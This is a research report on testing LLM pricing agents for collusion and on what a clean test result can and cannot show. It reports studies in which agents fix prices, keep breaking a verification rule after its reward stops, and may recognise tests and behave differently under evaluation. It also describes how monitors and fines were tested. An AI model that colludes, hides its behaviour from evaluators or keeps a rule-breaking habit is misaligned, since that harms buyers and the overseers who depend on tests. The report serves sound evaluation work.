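A search that tries many prompts tends to select ones that scored high by chance. Suppose 20 prompts each produce a cartel in 10 per cent of runs, and the tester runs each prompt five times. There is an 82 per cent chance that at least one prompt will produce a cartel in at least two of its five runs, so the highest-scoring prompt will usually appear to have a rate of 40 per cent or higher. To estimate its true rate, the tester has to run it again and count only the new runs.

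The new runs should use markets with different costs, demand and currency units, in case the prompt works only in the markets used for the search. Tian tested the final guidance in markets with different demand, and the agents again kept prices high and steady. These markets still had two sellers and the same demand formula, so the result may not hold in larger markets or auctions.

### Adding and removing communication

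In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a private channel on agents that work as a team on tasks such as dividing up software jobs. Any victims would therefore be other team members. In the test condition, two randomly chosen agents could also write to each other privately. Nothing in their instructions suggested using the channel against the others.

The study measured messages and actions separately. Another language model rated the messages from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion. For actions, the study calculated each agent's regret, which here means the extra reward it could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. The pair's advantage is the other agents' average regret minus the pair's average regret. If each member of the pair missed out on 1 point and each of the others missed out on 3, the pair's advantage would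 be 2.

Across 19 models, the private channel raised the message score by 0.51 on average, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.35 to 0.71. It raised the pair's advantage by 0.31, but the interval was −0.52 to 1.19, so the channel may not have changed the agents' actions at all. The models whose messages looked more collusive also did not reliably gain a larger advantage. A tester who read only the messages would have reported collusion in teams where nobody was measurably worse off.

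Nakamura and colleagues then extended the test of one model, GPT-4.1 mini, from 10 matched pairs of runs to 50. Its advantage rose by 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. They had picked this model because its advantage was high in the first 10 pairs, and they included those pairs in the 50, so the estimate may partly reflect luck. They present the result as exploratory.

The private channel also gave the pair more room to talk, and the study cannot fully separate this from the effect of secrecy. A tester could separate the two effects by giving another pair an extra channel of the same size that everyone can read. In a pricing test, the tester should compare prices and consumer surplus across all three conditions and report the message scores beside them.

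### Replacing partners and removing the incentive

*Sticky Collusion* tests whether coordination survives once its original conditions change. It uses a joint task from *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*, by Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026). Two agents each check a piece of code for bugs, then decide whether to accept the other's work. They may accept it only after reading the other's complete log. But each log is at least 2,000 characters long and each agent can send only two messages of 200 characters, so agents that follow the rule must always reject, even though the other's work is usually right and they earn 10 points for each correct verdict. Shi and colleagues found collusion, meaning that both agents accepted anyway, in 94 per cent of runs across ten models.

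In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono saved the histories of 45 pairs of agents when they accepted each other's work for the second time. Cahyono then continued each pair from that point several times, with a different change each time. The table shows how often both agents broke the rule in the next few episodes.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
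| Reward stops and agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Penalty of 10 points, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Both agents replaced, reward continues | 12% | 79% | 16% |
| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both memories wiped, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Stopping the reward had little effect on two of the three models. The penalty was a weaker test than it looks because it only cancelled the 10 points for a correct acceptance, so an agent that was sure of its partner's work lost nothing by accepting it rather than rejecting it. A larger penalty would show more clearly whether losing points can end the habit.

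When one agent was replaced after the reward stopped, the pair's collusion rate fell to zero because the newcomer always refused to accept unverified work. The agent that kept its memory still accepted it in 56 to 99 per cent of its verdicts, depending on the model. When the reward continued, the newcomer often learned to accept it too. Even when the newcomer was a different model, collusion returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs. A tester who replaces a partner should therefore measure each agent separately.

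Wiping both memories ended the collusion in every pair, but deleting only part of the record often did not. Without their past messages, GPT-6-Luna agents stopped colluding, while DeepSeek agents continued. A firm that plans to reset its agents after an incident should test the exact reset it would use.

It is unclear whether anyone was harmed in this experiment, because accepting a summary is a sensible response to a rule that nobody can follow. When Cahyono allowed complete logs through and planted faulty work, the colluding agents accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. The experiment is good evidence that a habit of breaking a rule can outlast the reward for breaking it, but not that these agents would keep exploiting outsiders.

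Cahyono also tried the method on a pricing market. Replacing one seller usually pushed prices out of the range that counted as collusion, but only because the new seller opened above the monopoly price. Such a test needs new agents that compete by default. If a model's new sellers price competitively under Fish and colleagues' sales prompt, a tester could let sellers form a cartel under the profit prompt, switch them to the sales prompt, and compare them with new sellers given only the sales prompt.

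### Applying the safeguards

A safeguard can be tested only where there is harm to prevent. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, two DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers with the sales prompt charged 1.40 on average, below the Nash price of 1.47, so a safeguard had nothing to correct. With the profit prompt, they charged 1.73. The table shows how three safeguards changed that result, with seven runs per row.

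| Safeguard | Average price | Nash price | Price index | Runs above Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.47 | 0.57 | 7 |
| Warning in the prompt | 1.58 | 1.47 | 0.24 | 6 |
| Expected damages | 1.51 | 1.47 | 0.08 | 3 |
| Third seller with random prices | 1.33 | 1.38 | −0.37 | 0 |

The warning told sellers that someone was monitoring the market. Under expected damages, a program added up each seller's past overcharges, multiplied the total by an estimated chance of detection, and subtracted the result from the profit shown to the seller. The sellers did not know the formula, and their plans contained no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator. The third seller set random prices around 1.47 and took some of the buyers. The sellers' average price was only about five cents below the new Nash price, although the effect looks large on the index. The third seller also increased competition,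 as an extra seller normally does, so the result does not show that it broke up a cartel.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared a written ban with an enforced rule, using three models and their three possible pairings. They ran 90 markets per condition. Half the markets reached the severe grade with no rule, and 44 per cent did so with a ban in the prompt, a difference that chance could easily explain. With the enforced rule, 6 per cent did.

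To enforce the rule, a program monitored the firms' output for signs of market division. It issued warnings, then fines of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit, and finally suspensions. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues reason that a sanction deters collusion when its cost, multiplied by the chance of incurring it, is at least as large as the gain from colluding. A ban without a penalty does not reduce that gain. In Lin and colleagues' market, dividing the goods raises a firm's profit by 356 per round, to 1,800. The lowest fine would take 630, so the program would have to impose it in at least 56 per cent of rounds to deter collusion, compared with 20 per cent for the highest fine.

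The program monitored the same market shares and specialisation that determine the grade, so the lower grades do not prove that buyers paid less. The firms' profits also fell, but the fines caused part of that drop.

The evidence on written bans is mixed. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* found that a plain ban lowered prices in most pairings, while *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* found that DeepSeek-R1 agents still tended to collude when told not to. The effect of a ban appears to depend on the model. In *Institutional AI*, the ban reduced the average grade for Grok-4 Fast from 3.2 to 2.4 on a scale from 0 to 4, but GPT-5 Mini's rose from 2.9 to 3.6. Each average comes from 15 runs, so these differences are uncertain, but they are a good reason not to assume that a ban tested on one model will work on another.

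The effects of safeguards that intervene directly also vary by model. Anto and Vazquez (2026), in *Oversight is Not Compliance*, tested three safeguards in a repeated two-seller market. One only logged prices, another asked the agent to revise its price once, and a third could veto the price. The veto brought Claude Sonnet 4 to the competitive benchmark. The revision request moved DeepSeek-Chat V3 past the benchmark, while GPT-5.4 mini kept its prices above the competitive level under all three. No single kind of written record, whether private notes, public justifications or a disclosure form, reliably showed how a model had interpreted the rule.

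A safeguard that stops the first harmful prompt may fail against the next one, and an operator who knows about the safeguard will look for prompts that still work. The tester should therefore repeat the search with the safeguard in place.

### Budgeting the runs

Suppose a retailer tests four sellers for 200 periods per run, so each run takes 800 calls to the model. The following plan assumes the worst prompt produces a cartel in about half of its runs.

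| Stage | Runs |
|---|---|
| Search over 20 prompts, five runs each | 100 |
| Planned prompt in unseen markets | 59 |
| Worst prompt found, in unseen markets | 59 |
| Same prompt with messages allowed | 59 |
| About 30 saved cartels resumed unchanged, with a new partner, and without the incentive | 90 |
| Worst prompt under each of three safeguards | 177 |
| Second search with the best safeguard in place | 100 |
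| Worst prompt from the second search, in unseen markets | 59 |
| Total | 703 |

The whole plan needs about 560,000 calls. If cartels form in 5 per cent of runs with the planned prompt, 59 runs give a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, provided the test detects every cartel. If positive controls show that it detects only 80 per cent of them, the tester would see cartels in only 4 per cent of runs and would need 74 runs for the same chance.

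The runs must also be independent. Resuming one saved market 59 times shows what can follow from that history, not how often cartels form. Varying the prompt also changes what the runs measure. If 5 per cent of reasonable prompts always led to a cartel, a single prompt run 59 times would probably not be one of them, while 59 randomly chosen prompts run once each would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one.

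Testing safeguards with the worst prompt also makes better use of a limited number of runs. With 59 runs per condition, a tester has about a four in five chance of detecting the effect of a safeguard that cuts the cartel rate from 50 to 25 per cent, but less than a one in five chance if it cuts the rate from 10 to 5 per cent.

### What agents can do and what they tend to do

A retailer could object that a determined search shows only what agents can be made to do. A cartel that appears after thousands of rewritten prompts may be weak evidence of how the agents behave with the prompt the retailer will use.

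The objection is right to distinguish capability from propensity. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) defines a capability as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried, and a propensity as a behavioural tendency, so a model can have the first without the second. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) finds that models with similar capabilities can perform differently because of their tendencies, and argues that tendencies need their own measurements. General ability is a poor substitute for these measurements, since *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's general ability and its safety score.

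The plan therefore produces two cartel rates: the rate with the planned prompt, which measures the agents' tendency to form a cartel in that setting, and the rate after the search, which measures their ability to form one. The retailer should report the rates separately, because their average would measure neither the tendency nor the ability.

Capability matters most when the threat is an adversarial operator, who will supply whatever instructions the agents need. These instructions can sound harmless. In a small test by Nakamura and colleagues, telling two agents to maximise their joint reward gave them a larger advantage than prompts that encouraged deception. A tester who writes only openly malicious prompts may therefore miss the worst case.

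The line between capability and tendency is less clear when an honest firm optimises its own prompts. Tian optimised for profit without asking for collusion, and a retailer might run a similar search for ordinary business reasons. If such a search led to a cartel in a test, the result would forecast what the retailer's own optimisation could produce. A tester can check this by running one search that rewards a single seller's profit and another that rewards joint profit.

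It also helps to report how much effort the search took and whether a careful manager would have approved the prompt it found. A cartel that appears after three rounds under ordinary business advice is a risk for honest firms, while one that appears only after thousands of attempts, under an explicit order to fix prices, is mainly evidence about deliberate misuse.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* goes further and argues that regulators should presume such agents will collude until firms show otherwise through tests of behaviour. In experiments, DeepSeek-R1 agents colluded despite instructions not to, which is evidence of a tendency to collude. But the same experiments also steered these agents towards strong competition, so the tendency can change with training. A certificate would therefore have to name the prompt, training and safeguards tested,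 and the firm would need a new test after changing any of them.

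## What a null result establishes and what it does not

Suppose the retailer carries out such a plan and finds no cartel in any market. It tells the competition authority that its agents will not collude when they set real prices. Besides the test results, that conclusion needs five premises:

- The tester ran enough markets to make it likely that a cartel would appear.
- The test would have detected a cartel if one had formed.
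- The simulated markets resemble the real ones in whatever leads agents to collude.
- The agents behave in a test as they do in real use.
- Nobody will select agents, prompts or partners for their tendency to collude.

The conclusion is unsupported if any one of these is false, and running more markets helps only with the first.

### How much clean runs rule out

Call a run clean if the test detects no cartel in it. If a share r of markets turns into cartels and the test catches them all, n independent runs will all be clean with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. The largest r for which this would still happen 5 per cent of the time is

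1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a simulation is run n times and the test finds no cartels, the upper limit on the cartel rate at 95 per cent confidence is close to 3/n when n is more than about 30. If the test catches only half of all cartels, the limit doubles.

| Clean runs | Upper limit, test catches every cartel | Upper limit, test catches half | Cartels in 10,000 similar markets at the second limit |
|---|---|---|---|
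| 10 | 26% | 52% | 5,200 |
| 20 | 14% | 28% | 2,800 |
| 100 | 3% | 6% | 590 |
| 300 | 1% | 2% | 200 |

If the true rate of coordination were above the limit, it would be surprising to see so many runs without any. The limit is not an estimate of that rate, which may well be zero.

A small study can show that agents are able to collude, because one cartel is enough, but showing that collusion is rare takes far more runs. Bichler and colleagues used five runs for each change to their agents' design, which was enough to reveal large differences in price. If five runs produced no collusion, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the collusion rate would still be 45 per cent.

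### Many runs of one deployment

The formula's limit applies only to the setup that produced the runs. If the retailer runs one model with one prompt 300 times and finds no cartel, it learns that this setup rarely forms cartels in this market. The authority may have a broader question, such as what share of the models and prompts firms might use would lead to cartels. For that question the retailer has tested only one deployment, so n = 1 and the formula gives an upper limit of 95 per cent. If it picks 30 deployments at random, runs each ten times and again finds no cartel, the same 300 runs lower the limit to about 10 per cent, provided that ten runs are enough to expose a deployment that colludes.

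Testing only one setup can be misleading. In Bichler and colleagues' simulations, 25 of 28 pairings of standard learning methods ended at competitive prices. But two copies of UCB, a method that favours prices whose profit might still turn out to be high, stayed near the price ceiling, with a price index of 0.93. A tester who picked one pairing at random would have had an 89 per cent chance of picking a competitive one. Rerunning that pairing with new random numbers would have made the tester more confident about it but given no evidence about how two copies of UCB behave.

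A null result under one prompt does not rule out coordination under another. A tester who had tried only the sales prompt in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* would have reported a null result and missed the high prices under the profit prompt.

Shared software also means that a small risk of collusion can affect every market at once. If each of 10,000 markets has its own 2 per cent chance of becoming a cartel, about 200 will become cartels. If they all use the same model, and there is a 2 per cent chance that the developer's next update makes it collusive, there will probably be no cartels, but there could be 10,000. The expected number is the same in both cases, but a regulator might reasonably worry more about the second risk, which cannot be measured by running the old version, however many times.

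### Would the test have caught a cartel?

Positive controls show how often a test catches agents known to collude, but the tester usually has only a few controls. The formula for clean runs works here too. If the test catches all ten controls, its true detection rate could still be as low as 0.05^(1/10), or 74 per cent. Allowing for this raises the upper limit that 300 clean runs place on the rate of collusion from 1 per cent to about 1.3 per cent.

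The controls also have to collude in the way the tester is worried about. A test that reliably catches sellers who punish price cuts may miss sellers who divide up the products, so its detection rate for the first kind is weak evidence of its detection rate for the second.

In Nakamura and colleagues' test of private channels, the measures based on messages and on actions flagged different models. When nothing encouraged the two agents sharing a channel to misuse it, the message score rose by at least one point for 2 of 19 models, while the pair's advantage over the other agents rose for 11. When the prompt told the pair to maximise their joint reward, each measure flagged 15 models.

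The first comparison is weak evidence that reading messages misses most collusion, because the threshold for actions was any rise above zero, and chance alone would put about half of the models above it. The second comparison is closer to a positive control. It suggests that each measure misses about one model in five, although some pairs may have tried to collude and failed. Nakamura and colleagues also knew which two agents shared the channel. A market with ten sellers has 45 possible pairs, and a tester who has to check them all must either accept more false alarms or demand stronger evidence and so miss more cartels.

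A test can also fail because it relies on the wrong measure of competition. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak et al., 2026) repeated a 1962 experiment with LLM agents in place of people. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers traded in a double auction for five rounds, and each knew only the highest price it could pay or the lowest it could accept. Supply and demand balanced at $2.00, with six trades per round. The human traders came close to this outcome by the fifth round. Struski and colleagues ran three models ten times each, and none of the models fully reached it.

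Despite its title, the study did not test for collusion, so it does not report a null result on it. Its results do show that a test based only on prices can miss lost gains from trade. GPT-5.4 agents traded at average prices between $1.82 and $2.13, which looked competitive. But they mostly improved their offers by one cent at a time, and many rounds ended before they had agreed. They completed between 2.2 and 3.8 trades per round on average and captured only 36 to 67 per cent of the possible gains from trade.

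Struski and colleagues give the opposite warning about studies that do find high prices. If LLM traders fail to reach the competitive price even when they are not colluding, a price above it is weak evidence of collusion. Researchers can address both errors by comparing the agents with placebo agents running the same model, as well as with the theoretical price.

### When the simulated market differs from the real one

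Researchers who simulate economies with learning agents have warned for years that results may not hold outside the simulation. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) built a small economy in which agents gathered wood and stone, traded and built houses while a learning program set their income taxes. In the simulation, the program's taxes improved the trade-off between equality and productivity by 16 per cent compared with a leading formula from tax theory. When people recruited online played the game for money, the trade-off was about the same under both systems, though the program's taxes still did better on a measure of welfare that gives more weight to people with low incomes. *The AI Economist* describes this as only a preliminary suggestion that the method could work more widely.

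Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) wrote that their conclusions "are not meant to be applied to any specific real-world economies". They called for simulations calibrated to real data and for policies that still work when reality differs from the simulation. One of their results differed even between their own simulations. The program and the tax formula did equally well in an economy where each agent made a single decision, but in the larger economy, with four agents trading over ten tax years, the program's taxes produced about 8 per cent more welfare than the formula's.

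The agents also learned to avoid tax, and their behaviour shows that a null result can depend on the rules. High earners shifted income between years to lower their total bill, but Zheng and colleagues did not see this under a simplified version of the US federal income tax, whose rates rise with income. Suppose, for example, that the tax is 50 per cent on the first 100 coins of a year's income and 10 per cent on anything above. An agent that earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 in total, while one that earns all 200 in a single year pays 60. If the rates are reversed, the steady earner pays 20 and the other still pays 60. A tester who looked for tax avoidance only under rising rates would have found none, although the same kind of agent would learn it once the rates changed.

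A pricing test has the same weakness. The agents may compete in the test because they cannot see one another's prices, then begin to collude when the retailer adds a data feed that shows them. The design choices that matter most are now fairly well known, so a tester can check whether each one differs between the test and actual use, but can only check for differences they have thought of.

*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) argues that economic simulations with LLM agents are too small and restricted to show how large groups behave, since many have two agents and fixed rules for interaction. For a pricing test, the fixed rules are a more serious problem than the size, because some real markets have only two or three sellers. An agent that can only name a price cannot email a rival, offer it a side payment or agree to stay out of its region. Finding no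 coordination in such a simulation is therefore no evidence about an agent that can do these things. There is also little evidence on how often simulated results carry over to live markets, because few studies observe agents trading together in one, as Ren and colleagues note in their survey of trading agents.

### Agents that recognise a test

An LLM agent may notice that a market is a test and change its behavior. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from real use evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, by asking which kind each record was. Their score, the AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between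 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of the three commercial developers scored highest in its family, so later models may do better.

These scores measure what a model can do when asked. They do not show that a pricing agent checks unprompted whether it is being tested, or that it would change its price. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examined both questions in open models. Of 37 models, 24 recognised tests better than chance, with a best score of 0.714. Part of this ability came from the format of the text. When format was no longer a clue, the best score fell to 0.622, and some models did no better than chance.

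Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests with different introductions to see whether framing changed their behaviour. Telling the models that a grader would assess the answer improved their behaviour no more than telling them that the situation was real. The share of requests they complied with fell by about 5 percentage points in the first case and about 6 in the second. Calling the situation hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 points. Models that were better at recognising tests tended to be less resistant to framing, with a correlation of −0.79. This was the only significant link of the 15 the study tested between its measures.

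Other evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is also mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. Reading an agent's reasoning does not settle whether it has noticed a test, because a model can distinguish tests from real use without writing about it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of all six models it studied differed between test prompts and prompts typical of real use.

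None of these studies measured prices, so even the direction of the effect on a pricing test is uncertain. An agent may compete harder than it would in a real shop if it thinks someone is checking, or collude more readily if it thinks no customer exists, as some of the vending-machine agents seem to have done.

A null result can be misleading if the agent recognises tests and behaves differently in them. Suppose an agent would form a cartel in 10 per cent of real markets, but recognises 80 per cent of tests and competes whenever it does. It will then form cartels in only 2 per cent of test markets. Twenty runs would find no cartel 67 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent if the agent never recognised a test. More runs would only estimate the 2 per cent test rate more precisely, leaving the 10 per cent rate in real markets undetected. Positive controls would not expose the problem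 either, because the tester has told the agents in them to collude during the test.

A tester can make a simulated market harder to recognise as a simulation by using real product names, realistic sales records and the same software the retailer will use in its shop. The tester can also run the same market twice, presenting it once as live and once as a simulation. If the agents' prices differ, the test result depends on whether they believe the market is real. If the prices are the same, the agents may not care whether the market is real, or they may have recognised both versions as simulations.

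### When someone selects the bad case

Average behaviour does not reliably predict what happens when people choose their software by its results. If one instruction in a hundred leads the sellers in a market to collude, a tester who draws an instruction at random has a 1 per cent chance of finding it, but an adversarial operator who knows about it will use it every time.

A few such operators can greatly increase the number of cartels. Suppose 10,000 markets each have their own operator, and 5 per cent of the operators look for the collusive instruction and find it. Their 500 markets become cartels, along with about 95 of the other 9,500, so the rate is about 6 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Honest firms can also increase the number of cartels without looking for collusion. If each operator tries ten instructions and keeps the most profitable, there is nearly a 10 per cent chance that the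 ten include the collusive one, which will often be the most profitable.

A tester can look first where collusion seems most likely. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) starts with 18 scenarios that vary conditions such as demand and the differences between generators' costs. It compares prices and profits in each scenario with what they would be if every generator bid its true cost, and checks whether the generators' bids move together. It then tests for tacit collusion in the scenarios that look most suspicious.

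If only one of the 18 scenarios led to collusion, a tester who picked three at random would miss it 83 per cent of the time. Finding no collusion in the three most suspicious scenarios is therefore stronger evidence than finding none in three random ones. But the strength of that evidence depends on the screening, which could miss agents that would punish price cuts but happened to be in a price war. If the tester finds collusion in the most suspicious scenarios, the share that collude will overstate how common collusion is across all 18.

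### A proof that does not cover profitable cartels

A mathematical proof could avoid the limits of sampling. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) offers one for a population of LLM agents that solve tasks together. At each step, agents bid for the right to act if they consider themselves able to help. The highest bidder pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, then acts and collects any reward from the task. Every agent also pays regular rent. The system removes agents whose wealth falls below zero and makes altered copies of the richest ones.

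Qi and colleagues prove that a malicious agent will go bankrupt in finite time with probability 1. The proof makes these assumptions:

- The situations in which agents act keep recurring.
- An agent's payoffs, meaning its rewards plus what the next agent pays it, are bounded and follow a pattern that does not change over time.
- The rent is above zero, and the system never stops charging it.
- In every recurring situation where the agent can bid, its bid exceeds its expected payoff by at least some fixed amount.

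Their last assumption also defines a malicious agent as one that loses money on average whenever it acts, so an agent that does harm at a profit does not count.

A second result covers groups. Payments between members cancel out, so a group's wealth depends on the rewards it earns, what outsiders pay it, and what it pays outsiders and the system for the right to act. Assuming that every subgroup that could survive loses money on average in these dealings, all the members will eventually go bankrupt. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that a cartel that at least breaks even "may persist or even form a monopoly".

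So the proof does not cover a profitable cartel. Suppose two colluding agents pay outsiders 5 for the right to act and receive a reward of 4 for a poor answer. They lose 1 each time and will go bankrupt. If they get a reward of 7 for the same poor answer, they gain 2 each time and the proof no longer applies to them. Malicious coordination, as defined at the start, requires the agents to gain at outsiders' expense, so the profitable case matters most. A system that kept profitable agents and copied the richest could spread collusion.

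The proof also has limits in the cases it covers. It doesn't limit how long a harmful agent can last, and one that starts with 100 and loses 0.1 per action will last for about 1,000 actions. Each new agent bids slightly more than its competitors the first time it is eligible, so even a harmful newcomer acts at least once. The assumption that payoffs stay fixed is a strong one in a changing population, since each agent's income depends on what the next one bids. Qi and colleagues also switch off payments and removals when they evaluate the trained population. If an operator deployed the agents that way, harmful ones would not be removed.

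### What a clean result is still worth

A null result from a sensitive test is real evidence against collusion. Suppose the authority thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the retailer's agents form cartels in 20 per cent of markets, and a 50 per cent chance that they never collude. The retailer then reports 20 runs in which a test that catches 90 per cent of cartels found none. If the agents colluded that often, the chance of finding no cartels in 20 runs would be only about 2 per cent, so the authority should lower its probability of collusion from 50 per cent to about 2 per cent. If the test catches only 10 per cent of cartels, the same result should lower the probability only to 40 per cent.

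The strength of a null result also depends on the market tested. The usual test market favours collusion, since *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* found that changing its features often lowers prices. Competition there is therefore stronger evidence against collusion than competition among five sellers with hidden prices. It is still not conclusive, because some models raised their prices when competing against a different model.

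The same finding supports the objection that simulations exaggerate collusion. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* replies that this objection would apply to any finding from a simulation, and that real markets have features that help sellers coordinate, such as predictable seasons and a stable set of competitors. The first reply overgeneralizes, because a simulation can represent one market well and another badly, and testers can investigate which features matter. The second is plausible for some markets, but others have erratic demand and frequent new entrants. Testers therefore have to work out for each market whether a simulation overstates or understates collusion.

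The certificate that the paper proposes would itself rest on a null result, so it would need all five premises.

No test can prove that a firm's agents will never collude, and nobody asks for such proof about human managers. A regulator can instead decide what rate of collusion it will tolerate and ask for enough evidence to rule out a higher one. If it would accept at most 10 cartels in 10,000 similar markets, the firm needs nearly 3,000 runs in which the test finds no cartel, even if the test would catch every one. That much testing may be reasonable for software that thousands of shops will use, but excessive for a single shop.

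### Matching the claim to the study

Different kinds of study support different claims, even when none of them finds collusion.

| Study that finds no collusion | Claim it supports | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Many runs of one deployment | This deployment forms detectable cartels at no more than a stated rate in this simulated market | Another prompt, model or data feed leads to collusion |
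| Runs of many randomly chosen deployments | Few deployments of the kinds sampled collude | An operator can find one that does |
| Forced price cuts | Rivals did not punish cuts of the size and timing tested | Prices are high without enforcement, or agents punish only repeated cuts |
| Review of messages and reasoning | The reviewer recognised no agreement | Agents coordinate through prices or hidden messages |
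| Search for the worst case | This search, with this budget, found no way to make the agents collude | A better search would succeed |
| Same market presented as live and as a simulation | The label did not change the agents' prices | Agents saw through both versions |
| Mathematical proof | The result holds wherever all the assumptions do | The real market breaks an assumption |

Suppose the retailer had found no cartels in its 20 runs, using a test that detected all ten of its positive controls. Dividing the 14 per cent limit by the lowest plausible detection rate, 74 per cent, gives 19 per cent. The retailer could then report that four copies of this model, with this prompt and program, form cartels of the kind in its controls in at most 19 per cent of simulated markets like the one tested. Because the figure combines two 95 per cent limits, the retailer can claim only 90 per cent confidence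 in it. To lower the figure to 1 per cent, it would need about 400 runs in which it found no cartel.

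## Comparing the simulation with real markets

Even if 400 runs showed no coordination, that result would apply only to simulated markets. Real markets have real customers, and rivals choose their own software, so market records can show whether prices rose after firms adopted pricing software and how much buyers lost. But researchers studying these records usually see neither the software nor the Nash price, which makes it much harder to say why prices rose.

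### German petrol stations

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They did not know which stations had adopted it, so they looked for abrupt changes in pricing patterns that suggest automation, such as a station changing its price far more often. Most of these changes happened around 2017.

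Simply comparing stations that adopted the software with those that did not could mislead, because a station might adopt it just when its margins were about to change anyway. Assad and colleagues therefore used decisions by brand headquarters to adopt the software. A national brand's decision makes each of its stations more likely to adopt, but it should not depend on conditions in any one town. The estimate could still be wrong if a brand changed other policies at the same time, because it would include their effects too.

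The 2020 working paper by Assad and the same co-authors reports that adoption raised margins by 9 per cent, but only at stations with a local competitor. In markets with two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted and rose by 28 per cent when both did. If the margin had been 8 cents a litre, a 28 per cent increase would add about €1.10 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank.

The 28 per cent rise in the stations' margins after they adopted the software is a smaller effect than in many simulations. In the two-seller market that Calvano and colleagues used, a margin 28 per cent above the Nash margin gives a profit index of about 0.45, compared with 0.85 for their Q-learners. This comparison assumes that the stations charged the Nash price before they adopted the software. If they were already charging more, their index would be higher than 0.45 and their final price closer to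 the monopoly price.

### What raised the margins?

Better demand forecasts are an unlikely explanation, because they should also have changed margins at stations with no local competitor. At least three other explanations fit the results.

| Explanation | When margins should rise | Evidence that would help to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Both programs learned to collude | Gradually, after both stations adopt | Training records and forced price cuts in a copy of the market |
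| Both programs follow a rule to match price cuts quickly | Soon after the second station adopts | The programs' code and settings |
| A shared supplier aligns the two prices | Only when both stations use that supplier | The supplier's contracts and data |

The second explanation does not involve learning. A station that cuts its price at noon wins extra customers until its rival reacts. That could take until the next morning if the rival's manager checks prices once a day, but only a few minutes if software checks them. When both stations react within minutes, neither has much reason to cut its price.

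The third possibility is that a supplier could act as a hub, using its software to coordinate the stations. Clark and Ershov (2023) discuss this in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a shorter article based on the same research. They also say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the software firms or petrol brands they mention.

The timing of the increase would help to distinguish learning from a fixed rule, but not conclusively, because margins could also climb gradually as managers learned to adjust the settings. The study is therefore good evidence that software can raise prices when both competitors use it, but much weaker evidence that the software learned to do so on its own.

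Online marketplaces raise the same difficulty. The CMA names one other field study that supports concern about algorithmic collusion, Musolff's work on price wars and tacit collusion in e-commerce. It also describes a 2016 case in which two poster sellers agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and used pricing software to carry out the agreement. A researcher who saw only their prices might have concluded that the sellers' programs had learned to cooperate.

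### Rents set with one supplier's software

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US government sued it in August 2024 and added six landlords to the case in January 2025. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) alleges that landlords gave RealPage nonpublic data, such as new leases and renewal offers, which RealPage used to recommend rents to their competitors. The complaint alleges one agreement to share the data and another to use software that both RealPage and the landlords knew would align the landlords' prices.

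Some of the alleged alignment was built into the software. It used competitors' data to calculate a price floor and a price ceiling for each property, but it enforced only the floor. If the floor was $1,500 and the ceiling $1,800, the software would raise a recommendation of $1,400 to $1,500 but could leave one of $1,900 unchanged. Such a rule pushes rents up even if the program has not learned to collude.

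Under RealPage's settlement with the Justice Department, its software may no longer use competitors' nonpublic data to recommend rents, with narrow exceptions. Any nonpublic data it uses to train its models must be at least 12 months old and must not come from active leases. Any limits on price changes must apply equally to increases and decreases, and RealPage may not reward landlords for accepting its recommendations. A judge had approved the settlement by May 2026, as Dixon reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (2026). According to WSOC-TV, the settlement did not require RealPage to admit wrongdoing.

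Renters had brought their own lawsuits, and a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). Because both cases ended in settlements, neither court ruled on whether the software had raised rents or by how much.

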